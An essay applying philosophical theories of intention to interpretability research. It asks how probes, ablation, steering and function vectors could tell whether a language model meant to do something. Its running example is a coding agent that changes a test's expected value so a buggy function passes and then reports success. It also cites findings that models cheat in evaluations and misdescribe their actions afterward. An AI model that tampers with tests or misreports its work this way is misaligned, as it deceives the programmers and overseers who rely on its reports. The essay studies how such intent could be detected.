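# Philosophical theories of intention as tests for intent in neural networks

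## What an intention is said to be, and what can be measured inside a network

An intention is what separates doing something on purpose from doing it by accident or by mistake. Philosophers of action ask what intentions are and how they explain what people do. Courts and ordinary people rely on this distinction when they judge an act, because the same injury can be a crime or a misfortune depending on what the person who caused it meant to do. People now also ask about intention in artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Unlike a court judging a person, researchers studying a network can record everything it computes, change part of the computation and run it again.

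A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands. Suppose a programmer asks one to make a project's test suite pass. One automated test fails because the function it checks, which should round prices correctly, has a bug. The agent leaves the function alone and changes the expected price in the test file to the wrong one the function returns. The suite then passes, and the agent reports success.

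The agent may have meant to cheat, making the code appear to work while knowing that the programmer wanted code that did work. It may have misread the task and thought that the test was out of date and the function was correct. Or it may have overwritten the price by accident, for example while tidying the layout of the test file. The edited file is identical in all three cases.

Agents cheat at very different rates. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios built from ordinary tasks, while those running on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% (both models date from November 2026). Users also complain of agents tampering with tests, which accounts for 45 of the 3,607 incidents in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This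 is really bad*, a collection of unverified public reports.

These figures measure conduct, which does not establish intent. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report on computer hacking exercises by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, uses "cheating" for any step outside the rules or scope of a task, "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". Every model AISI examined tried to cheat some of the time. Asking the models afterwards did little to establish intent, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often called it allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect genuine misunderstanding. The reasoning that models write out as they work often left out the offending step. Some transcripts do show a model considering whether the step would be cheating and then taking it, which looks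 damning, but an investigator cannot count on finding such evidence.

More behavioural tests would narrow down the explanations. The programmer could add "do not edit the tests" and run the agent again. If it now repairs the function, the misreading explanation gains some support, but an agent that cheats only where no rule forbids it would also repair the function. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence to argue that a system's performance is evidence about its underlying competence, but that further evidence can always overturn conclusions drawn from it. They recommend better-controlled experiments and also examining the mechanism. Examining the mechanism requires some idea of what to look for, and philosophers disagree about that.

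### Three uses of the word and three theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three forms of intention. People have intentions for the future, such as finishing an article by the end of the month. They act with an intention, such as typing in order to write an opening sentence. And they do things intentionally. All three could apply to the coding agent. If it decided early on to rewrite the test later, it had an intention for the future. If it rewrote the test to make broken code look sound, that was the intention with which it acted. Accident and misreading are different excuses, because an agent that overwrote the price by accident did not change it intentionally, while an agent that misread the task did, but without the discreditable further aim.

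Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* began the modern debate, found it implausible that the word simply has three meanings, and concluded that people are "pretty much in the dark" about the concept. A theory of intention therefore has to explain how the three uses are related. *Towards a convincing account of intention* (Conradie, 2014) identified Anscombe, Donald Davidson and Michael Bratman as the three most influential theorists and assessed their accounts against five requirements, including this one. None of the accounts met all five, which is a reason to test parts of each theory separately instead of first choosing one theory.

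Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" explains acting with an intention by a pair of attitudes. One is a pro-attitude, which is any favourable leaning (a want, a value, a sense of duty) towards actions of some kind. The other is a belief that this particular action is of that kind. Davidson called the pair the primary reason and held that it explains the act by causing it. On this account, the agent wants to do whatever makes the test suite pass and believes that changing the expected price will do so, and the two attitudes together cause the edit. Mentioning the agent's intention redescribes the edit in terms of this reason and does not add a third item to the want and the belief. Davidson later saw that this account doesn't cover intentions that haven't been acted on. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no act to redescribe. By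 1978 Davidson treated an intention as an all-out judgement that the action is desirable, which is still an attitude.

In Bratman's planning theory, an intention is a distinct state of commitment, not a combination of wants and beliefs. "We are planning creatures", Bratman writes in *Two Faces of Intention*, and people sometimes settle in advance on one of several options that are equally attractive given everything they want and believe. Their wants and beliefs don't favor the option they chose, so the intention must be something more. It controls what the person does when the time comes, tends to persist without being reconsidered, and serves as the starting point for reasoning about means. Bratman adds that rational intentions should be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs, and that someone who intends an end should also intend the means they think necessary for it.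 A coding agent that had settled on changing the test would stop considering whether to repair the function and start looking for the right file and line.

For Anscombe, an act is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The same act can be described truly in many ways. The coding agent's single edit changes a number, makes a test suite pass and conceals a bug, and it may be intentional under some of these descriptions but not others. People know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves, and Anscombe called this practical knowledge. She drew no sharp line between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A", and saw no need to posit a mental state behind the act to connect the three uses of "intention".

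Philosophers disagree about whether an intention is a mental state. Davidson explained intention in terms of mental states and Bratman takes it to be one, while many of Anscombe's followers deny that it is a state of any kind. Michael Thompson holds that to intend something is already to be under way towards doing it, however faintly. An action can be under way without ever being completed, as when a person is crossing the road but never reaches the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficult case for this view, in which a person intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turn. Nothing they are doing is part of a walk by the shortest route, so it is hard to explain how they can still be aiming at one unless the intention is in the mind. If Thompson is right, a researcher who looks for the part of a network that *is* the intention has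 misunderstood the task. The researcher would still have things to measure, because anything an agent knows about its own act, and any answer it can give to "Why?", depends on something it computes.

### What researchers can measure and change

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner describe it, each token starts out as a list of numbers, and the list passes through many layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes the results on. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process it within a position. The multipliers in the weighted sums are called weights. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay fixed. The numbers that the network computes from an input are its activations, and they differ with every input. The network finally produces a probability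 for each possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

The difference between weights and activations matters for questions of intent. A general tendency to take shortcuts would be stored in the weights. Whatever the agent was trying to do in this one edit has to show up in the activations, or in text that it has already written and rereads as it continues.

The simplest instrument is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. They collect activations *h* from labeled examples and fit a list of weights *w* so that the score *w · h* is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) includes a probe that is close to the case of the coding agent. It is trained to distinguish correct programs from programs with hard-coded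 answers that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones.

A probe needs someone to decide beforehand what to look for. Features offer a more open search. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things, apparently because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature, and with luck it stands for one identifiable thing. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations that it receives. A transcoder, which Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain clearly, takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out:

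*z = f(Eh + b)*, and then *y ≈ Dz + c*

Here *h* is the layer's input, *y* is its output, *z* is a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and *f* is a simple function that helps keep them at zero. Training sets *E*, *D*, *b* and *c*. People then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the words whose probability it raises.

Such a label names only a topic. Hanna and Ameisen found features for words that a model was about to use, but these features seemed simply to represent the word, whether or not the model was planning. A feature for "test file" could be part of a plan to edit the file, a prediction that someone will edit it, or a passing mention of it. Philosophers distinguish the first two by direction of fit, but in a network we can distinguish the three only by the feature's effects.

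Researchers find the effects by changing the network's activations. Ablation removes a component's contribution. For a feature *i* with activation *fᵢ* and direction *dᵢ*, this means subtracting *fᵢdᵢ* from the activations before the network continues its computation. Steering adds a direction or strengthens one already present. Patching copies activations from one run into another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas weakened, while those for saying the name of a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate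 step, though it also uses a memorised shortcut in parallel.

A circuit is a traced set of features and the causal links between them that produce a given output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLP layers with transcoder features, calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one on a single prompt, and prune the result, which can otherwise have millions of links. For a small 18-layer model, the best substitute model picked the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. The researchers can add correction terms to make the outputs match exactly on a chosen prompt, but the two models could still reach the same output by different routes. A traced circuit is therefore a hypothesis that has to be tested by intervening in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues did this, and fixed their labels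 before measuring any effects. They reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also holds attention fixed, so it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why.

### Information that is there and information that does something

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a network, but the network uses that information only if changing it changes what the network does. Information can be decodable but unused even in a very small network. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny models to close strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where every closing bracket must match the latest one still open. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions that carry depth did not reduce accuracy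 on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket back to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a link chosen at random. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run fully restored performance when done after that attention step, but had no effect when done before it.

However, further interventions inside the calculation that decides where attention goes showed that depth does play some part there. The network therefore does use depth, though not at the place where the researchers first intervened. Circuit tracing holds the attention calculation fixed, so a search through features alone could have missed depth's role in it.

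A model can carry the information it needs without using it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer found the right answer 74% of the time on trials where the model had just given a wrong one, about 37 times the rate of chance. Suppose a probe finds that, when the coding agent edits the test, its activations carry the information that the programmer wants the function repaired. That information may have had no more effect on the edit than the right answers had on the model's output in those trials, so the finding wouldn't show that the agent knew and did it anyway. A person who failed to use information in this way would be closer to careless than to cheating.

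Tiwari and colleagues studied a case closer to deceit. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and used a truth probe that other researchers had built. They ranked the model's features by how strongly the probe weights them, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing features near the top of both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap between the first two groups was smaller in the repeats (12.2% against 8.5% on statements not used for the ranking), so the order is better supported than the size of the difference. In one test, 86 of 90 flips went from "true" to "false", and the model became no more accurate. These features control the answer, but removing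 them did not make the model honest, so it would be wrong to call them the source of its deceit.

A network can also use information that probes fail to find, so a negative probe result does not show that the information is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping activations in the middle layers changed the count even though probes could recover little about number there.

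### What a checkable criterion must supply

A claim that a network had a certain intention needs more behind it than a probe. To be checkable, a criterion has to supply four things:

1. A named role, meaning a job that some theory gives to intentions, stated so that a network could turn out to have nothing that does it.
2. A measurement that picks out the candidate for the job before anyone tests it.
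3. An intervention on the candidate, with a comparison such as removing the same number of random features.
4. A result that would count against the claim.

Hanna and Ameisen show that this is possible, for planning in a modest sense. To play this role, a representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, and must also shape the words before it so that they fit. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin early, but it would have said "is" regardless, so it doesn't meet the second condition. "Someone who handles financial records is" makes a better test, because the model should say "an" only if it already represents "accountant". The researchers used a fixed rule to identify the features for the coming word. They set these features to zero where the Qwen-3 models (an open family of several sizes) had succeeded, and multiplied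 them by five where the models had failed. When the right word was "an", the first change lowered performance and the second raised it, but performance barely moved when the right word was the more common "a". Boosting random features brought no improvement. Models can also fail this kind of test. When the same models completed rhyming couplets, even the large ones showed no sign of shaping the line to suit its last word.

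The same can be done on paper for the coding agent. Suppose that cheating requires the agent to expect the programmer to take the passing suite as proof of working code, and requires this expectation to help cause the edit. Researchers would look for the expectation in the activations just before the agent opens the test file, remove it, and let the agent continue. If the agent then edits the test as often as it does after random features are removed, the charge of cheating, defined this way, fails. If the edit came from a misreading, adding the information that the test is correct should make the agent go back to the function. If the edit was a blunder, a representation of the new price as the thing to write should not have helped cause it.

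The three tests are unlikely to be equally easy, and a null result is weaker evidence than it looks. Sharma and colleagues removed depth from one place in a network and found no effect, then intervened in another place and found one. This happened even though the network had only two layers and they had chosen the task because its hidden structure can be computed exactly.

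## Telling a representation that directs output from one that predicts it

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists match, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If both lists have "butter" on them but the man bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong and the detective should correct it. The shopper's list is not wrong. He bought the wrong thing, and changing his list to "margarine" would not fix that. Anscombe called this a mistake of performance, not of judgement.

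Philosophers call the difference direction of fit. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, gives an everyday example in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*. One person believes there is beer in the fridge, and another intends to put some there. Both have the same situation in mind. If they find the fridge empty, the first should drop the belief, while the second should go and get some beer.

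The test file in our running example is a shopping list in this sense, because its expected price is what the function ought to return. When the function returned a different price, the coding agent changed the test file. If the agent misread the task, it mistook the file for a detective's record that had gone out of date.

We can tell the shopper's list from the detective's by watching how each person uses it. This is harder with a language model because its output is both a forecast and an instruction. During pretraining, the model's probabilities for the next token are forecasts of text someone else wrote. When a forecast is poor, training adjusts the weights, much as a detective would correct his list. When the same model writes, a program draws a token from the same kind of probabilities and adds it to the text, so a forecast that "butter" comes next can put "butter" there. The activations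 can be the same in both uses.

Timing also matters, because a model processes the whole of a user's prompt before it writes anything. Williams points out that a representation active during that phase isn't yet producing any text. The same representation might therefore describe something in the prompt at first and direct the model's output only later, when it starts writing. If a feature representing the wrong price is active while the agent reads the test file, researchers have not yet found anything that directs an edit, although later steps may draw on that feature.

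### Intention as a belief about what one will do

Some philosophers think that predicting an action and intending it are the same state in people too. "I am going to post the letter" expresses an intention in the words of a prediction, and Paul Grice noticed that "I intend to post it, but I might not" sounds peculiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of the view. In 1989 David Velleman described an intention as an expectation that fulfils itself, arises from a desire to see it fulfilled, and represents itself as doing both. People want to know what they are doing, so someone who expects to walk to the post office has a motive to walk there and be right. Kieran Setiya, like Gilbert Harman before him, takes an intention to be a belief about what one is doing or will do that can guide and motivate action through reasoning about what to do.

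The main objection for our purposes is what Bratman called the problem of promiscuity. People expect to do many things that they don't intend, such as tripping over a step or mispronouncing a word. If a general tendency moved them to live up to their expectations, it would move them to trip as strongly as it moves them to post a letter. Another objection comes from Davidson's example of a man who is making ten carbon copies as he writes. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing that they are all coming through, so he seems to have the intention without the belief. Grice also objected that if deciding to do something means believing, without prior evidence, that one will do it, then decision is "licensed wishful thinking".

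Defining intention as self-fulfilling expectation alone counts too many things as intentions, and this problem is much worse for a language model than for a person. A model's forecasts about its own next words tend to come true, and always by the same means. If the code so far looks careless, the model may forecast more careless code and thereby write it. Under this definition, the model would intend every slip it made, and nobody could distinguish a mistake from cheating. The other conditions in Velleman's and Setiya's definitions therefore have to make that distinction. Velleman requires an aim that moves the model to fulfil the expectation, and Setiya requires the expectation to work through reasoning about what to do. Next-token prediction doesn't automatically supply either of these, so researchers would have to look for them.

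Grice's complaint has less force here. Harman and Velleman reply that someone may form a belief without prior evidence if they know that it will be true, and well supported, once they have formed it. A model's forecast of its own next word comes close to meeting that condition, but only for the words themselves. If an agent forecasts the sentence "All tests pass", the forecast produces the sentence but doesn't change whether the tests pass. If the agent then runs the tests and gets an error message, its expectation doesn't match the world, as in the butter and margarine example. The two directions of fit should lead to different behaviour in such cases.

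### One outcome by more than one route

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what a state that shapes behaviour must do to count as a representation. Many states reliably cause things without representing them. For example, the heart's contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but we wouldn't describe them as instructions to the blood. Similarly, when a motoneuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts. Ward calls such states triggers and thinks that an ordinary causal explanation covers them completely.

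On this account, it is worth calling a state a representation when doing so helps explain how a system reaches the same outcome under varying conditions. For example, one state in a monkey's premotor cortex leads to grasping whether the object is slippery or awkwardly shaped, though the fingers move differently each time. Similarly, a person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to the grocery store or, if short of time, ask a neighbour. Ward concludes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means roughly that fine changes in the state produce fine changes in the outcome. This excludes the brain states that keep people balanced, which contribute to throwing a ball without representing the throw. The state needs only the capacity to produce different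 behaviours, so it still qualifies if it has always produced the same grasp but would have sent the arm around an obstacle.

The account depends on how finely we divide behaviours. A heart can pump blood at 80 beats a minute or at 90, and if those count as two behaviours, the account implies that the heart represents. Ward offers two replies and admits that both have problems. We could divide behaviours according to the purpose of the explanation, but then the same state might be a representation for one researcher and not for another. Or we could count two behaviours as different only when the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently, but this may be circular. The problem is especially serious for text, because almost any two continuations differ by at least a word. Experimenters can limit it by deciding before a run which continuations count as separate routes.

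Some philosophers who study signalling games hold the rival view that a signal is more of a command the more tightly it is tied to a single act. Ward answers that they assume from the start that the signal represents something. Tight coupling by itself would not rule out the heart. The two views could be reconciled if the command is tied tightly to a distant result and only loosely to the movements that achieve it.

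By this standard, a feature that only raises the probability of "accountant" as the next word is a trigger. Hanna and Ameisen also required their features to change the word before it from "a" to "an". Under Ward's still stricter criterion, the same feature should also lead to "accountant" when something has blocked the sentence the model would normally have written.

Researchers can test this by picking an outcome and identifying the state that supposedly directs the model toward it. They let the model start writing, then divert the text, either by inserting words that lead elsewhere or by changing the activations so that the model writes such words itself. If the state changes to suit the new text and the model continues from there, the state was a forecast, like the detective's list. If the state persists and the model finds another way to the outcome, the state was directing the text.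 If the state persists but the model does what it always does and misses the outcome, the state was a trigger.

The test needs a control because models learn from human text, and people often correct themselves when they write. A detective who knows the shopper well might predict that he will notice the margarine and take it back. Similarly, a model might return to its subject only because writers who stray usually do. Researchers should therefore also give the model the off-course text without the supposed directing state and check whether it recovers anyway.

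### Models that recover from being steered

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, ran an experiment close to this one. They gave five open models 38 requests for explanations and added the direction of an unrelated feature to each model's activations at every token of its answer. In one case, they asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards human body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and turned to probability. A second model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

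Recoveries like this are rare. Llama-3.3-70B openly started again in 7.4% of steered answers and did better the second time in 3.8%. The four smaller models did this in fewer than 1% of answers. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials, so the steering caused the restarts. The judge counted only restarts that the model announced, so a model could have drifted back to the subject unnoticed.

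For the control, the researchers gave the openings of the off-topic answers to the same model, unsteered, as the start of its own answer. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, so the restarts can be explained without supposing that the model monitors its own activations.

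This doesn't establish that the representation is a forecast, because a shopper following a list also discovers by looking in the bag that he bought margarine instead of butter. The distinction depends on what the model compares the text with. The obvious candidate is the user's question, which stays in the prompt and is available at every step. The model may be using the prompt as the shopper uses the list, with no lasting internal state that represents the target answer.

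The steering continues after the restart, so something must also keep the answer on the subject. McKenzie and colleagues compared the relevance of continuations in three conditions across 447 recoveries. Steered text with nothing before it scored 8.7. Steered text that followed a supplied on-topic passage, matched in length to the model's own corrected text, scored 30.4. The model's own text after its correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic words thus account for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may arise because the model's own correction is more helpful context than a generic passage, or because correcting itself activates other internal mechanisms. Selection may also explain some of the gap, because a run counted as a recovery only if the later attempt scored higher than the first, and no such filter applied to the supplied passages.

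To find features involved in the restarts, they compared answers paired with their own questions to answers paired with somebody else's, and found 26 features that distinguished the two. Setting these to zero cut the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features of similar activity did not reduce recoveries. About half of the 26 were more active on mismatched answers, which makes them more like a shopper noticing the margarine than like the word "butter" on the list. The model sometimes corrects the text, as a shopper would, but the experiment does not identify a state that represents the intended answer and survives the push, which Ward's criterion would require.

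The wording of a correction is weak evidence. When the researchers trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, with phrases like "wait, that's not right", but its restarts were no more successful at returning to the question.

The same kind of push would be informative with the coding agent. Suppose the programmer makes the test file read-only and runs the agent again. An agent that was trying to get the suite to pass should look for another way to do it, for instance by making the function return the expected price for that one input. An agent that overwrote the price by accident had no goal in doing so, so it should not try to get the same result another way. If the agent repairs the function, we learn less, because a repair would both make the suite pass and make the code work.

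### Function vectors

Function vectors are the best-studied candidates for an internal state that directs a model's output. Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found them in models inferring a task from examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model answers "dirty", although the prompt doesn't say that the task is to give opposites. The researchers wanted to know what carries the task from the examples to the answer.

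Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, give a clear account of the procedure. An attention layer consists of several units called heads, each of which moves its own information between positions. The researchers run the model on many antonym prompts that it gets right, record what each head outputs at the last token, and average the results. This gives an average output *ā* for every head. Next they shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate any task, and replace one head's output with its average from the good prompts. The effect of head *a* is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer *y*:

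*effect(a) = P(y | shuffled prompt, a set to ā) − P(y | shuffled prompt)*

Only a few heads have a large effect. The function vector for the task is the sum of their averages:

*v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₖ*

The researchers then add *v* to the activations in one layer while the model processes a new prompt, which can be a single word. If the prompt is "common" and they add the antonym vector, the model answers "rare".

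The vector evidently has an effect, and it does more than predict a particular word, because the same antonym vector that gives "rare" after "common" should give "down" after "up". A technique called the logit lens treats a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final ones, to show which word they would produce. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) expected function vectors to fail where the lens found no sign of the right answer. But in tests of 4,032 pairings of vectors and prompt templates, across 12 tasks and six models, vectors could steer a model even where the lens did not reveal the answer. A function vector looks more like an instruction for computing the answer than an early copy of it.

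Whether the vector meets Ward's criterion depends on what we count as different behaviours. If the outcome is "the opposite of the given word appears", the vector produces it through many different words. A sceptic could answer that the vector switches on a single operation, which gives different results for different inputs. Varying the format is a fairer test, because an antonym takes a different form in a French exercise or a multiple-choice question, and a state that aims at antonyms should produce the right form in both.

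Function vectors do badly on this test. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, from open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between the open-ended and multiple-choice formats, with a similarity close to 0 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Within one type of format, the average similarity was 0.90.

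The researchers also searched for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. They call the summed outputs of these heads concept vectors. The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, and their top five had no heads in common in any of the four models.

Opiełka and colleagues then tried both kinds of vector on a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with English–French translations and ended with "salty". Without an added vector, Llama-3.1-70B gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of *salé*, the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which next tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when they added an antonym vector.

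| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for sweet, such as *sucré* and *doux*. The bracket starts an answer in the multiple-choice prompts but is useless here. The function vector reproduces the behaviour that suited its old prompt even when the new prompt calls for a different one, so across formats it behaves more like a trigger. Concept vectors still pushed the output towards "sweet", but their gains on English prompts were generally smaller, and they had almost no effect on a bare word. The heads that most strongly drive the answer are therefore not the ones that represent the relation consistently across formats.

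A task doesn't have a single function vector, even within one language. Davidson and colleagues extracted vectors from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and compared them with vectors from examples of the same tasks. Of the 20 most effective heads for each, only seven were shared in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Researchers who learned to recognise a task from one way of setting it could easily miss it when it is set another way, which is a problem for monitoring an agent for a particular aim.

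### What a state does and what it is for

Even if a function vector passed every test, the tests would show only what it causes. Williams, whose paper on intention-like representations reaches mixed conclusions, distinguishes this causal role from a proper function, which is what something is supposed to do. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist today partly because they pumped blood in the past, but not because they made the noise, so only pumping is their proper function. Some philosophers hold that a state is directive only if its proper function is to bring something about.

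Whether a language model's representation has the function of directing output would depend on how the model was trained. In next-word training, the model predicts text that a human has already written, so its representation of a coming word can't affect whether that word appears. Training preserves the representation only because it improves the predictions. If the representation later produces text, its power to do so may be a convenient side effect, like the noise of the heart. In reinforcement learning, the model instead trains on answers it writes itself. A program or a person scores them, and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training can then preserve a state because of the output it causes. Williams suggests that some models may therefore have states whose proper function is to direct output, while in others the same kinds of state cause output without having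 that function.

Coding agents have usually had both kinds of training, so the argument has to be applied to each state separately. Researchers can compare versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Davidson and colleagues did something similar, though not to settle this point. They found that function vectors from instructions were much more effective in models that had been through later training. These vectors arose from both supervised fine-tuning, which is still next-word training on supplied answers, and preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people prefer. Yet vectors taken from the later models could also steer the earlier ones. The machinery that responds to the instruction was therefore apparently present before the later training, which gives it a mixed training history.

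*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics (2026)* rejects the appeal to history and argues that an AI system has the functions for which people design, deploy or use it. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text. A component's function is what it contributes to the system's functions, whether or not the engineers know about it. Roman builders didn't know that minerals in their concrete formed tiny plates that resist cracking, but forming those plates was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete last in seawater.

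This is a sensible way to interpret components that help a model do its job, but it is less suitable for a model that has done something wrong. Nobody deployed the coding agent to hide a bug, so a state that led it to hide one would have no such function and could at most be a malfunction. The historical account can treat the same state as directive. If training rewarded passing test suites and never checked whether the agent had edited the tests, it may have strengthened the state because the state led to passing suites. To support that claim, researchers would need to show that the state grew stronger during that training, and that removing it makes the agent less likely to find a second way to pass when the first is blocked.

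## Belief and desire as the joint cause of an act

A primary reason, in Davidson's 1963 account, consists of a pro-attitude and a belief. The two have opposite directions of fit, and together they explain an act only under some description of it. In his example, someone comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a prowler. The person's desire for light and belief that flipping the switch will provide it form a primary reason for turning on the light. The person has no primary reason for alerting the prowler, whom they know nothing about, even though the same finger movement did both.

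Davidson argued that a belief and a desire together cause an act, starting from the fact that people often have reasons they don't act on. A woman may want some exercise and also want to avoid her neighbour, and know that taking the stairs would achieve both. Suppose she takes them only to avoid the neighbour. She has both reasons but acts on only one, so acting for a reason must require more than having it. Davidson thought causation was the best candidate for what is missing.

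According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Wilson and Carl Ginet treat doing one thing in order to do another as basic, and deny that it consists in a mental state causing a movement. This makes it harder for them to explain why anyone who does A in order to do B must want to do B and believe that A is a means to it. Davidson's account avoids this difficulty because it explains the act by that desire and belief.

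The causal claim is the most useful part of the account for research on networks, because researchers can remove a candidate reason and see whether the act still happens. If an agent has two reasons that would each have been enough, removing only one won't stop the act, so researchers also have to remove both together.

### What to look for in the coding agent

Researchers applying the account to a network need to find a belief-like state, a desire-like state, and a route by which the two jointly cause the output. If the coding agent cheated, it wanted to make the test suite pass and believed that changing the expected price would work. If it misread the task, it wanted to bring the tests up to date and believed, falsely, that this test was out of date. It changed the price intentionally in both cases, but for different primary reasons. If it overwrote the price by accident, a desire and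 a belief may explain why it was tidying the file, but no such pair explains the new price.

A want and a belief combine differently from two separate pushes towards the same output. Suppose researchers can switch the agent between wanting the suite to pass and wanting it to fail, as a programmer might when checking that a failure sets off an alarm. Suppose they can also switch what it believes the edit will do. If the pair causes the edit, they should see this pattern:

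| | Believes the edit makes the suite pass | Believes the edit makes the suite fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the suite to pass | edits | leaves the test alone |
| Wants the suite to fail | leaves the test alone | edits |

Write *p(w, b)* for the probability of the edit given want *w* and belief *b*. Then:

*p(pass, pass) − p(pass, fail) > 0*, but *p(fail, pass) − p(fail, fail) < 0*

The same change of belief makes the edit more likely under one desire and less likely under the other. If the belief simply promoted the edit, it would make the edit more likely whatever the agent wanted. The size of the effect might still vary, because a probability already close to 1 has little room to rise. Researchers should therefore look for the change of sign. They could produce some of the four cases by rewording the prompt, but to tie the pattern to particular internal states they would have to patch those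 states in from other runs.

### Four standards for a belief

People's bets reveal what they believe, but a language model can't collect winnings and may have no desire for them. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. They set four standards that such a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

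Accuracy means that the beliefs a probe detects should mostly be true on subjects the model ought to know about. Researchers credit a model with beliefs partly to explain why it does well, and true beliefs help explain that. But they can only test accuracy on settled facts, which are also easy to verify online and widely believed in the West. An accurate probe may have detected one of these other properties instead of truth.

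Coherence means that the beliefs a probe attributes to a model should fit together. If the probe indicates that the model believes Paris is in France, it should also indicate that the model disbelieves that Paris is not in France, and rephrasing a sentence should not change the result. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probe should not indicate that the model believes the number is both even and odd. Coherence isn't enough by itself, because a probe could be tracking what most Westerners believe, which is also fairly coherent.

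Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work for the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and every other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that represented truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could decode them only on subjects they had already studied.

Finally, the model has to use the state as a belief. This is the hardest standard to test, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. Having more true beliefs helps a model whether it is honest or trying to deceive. Similarly, on Davidson's account, a belief explains an act only together with a pro-attitude, such as a desire. Researchers therefore can't fully test for a belief without some idea of the desire that goes with it.

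### How far truth directions meet the standards

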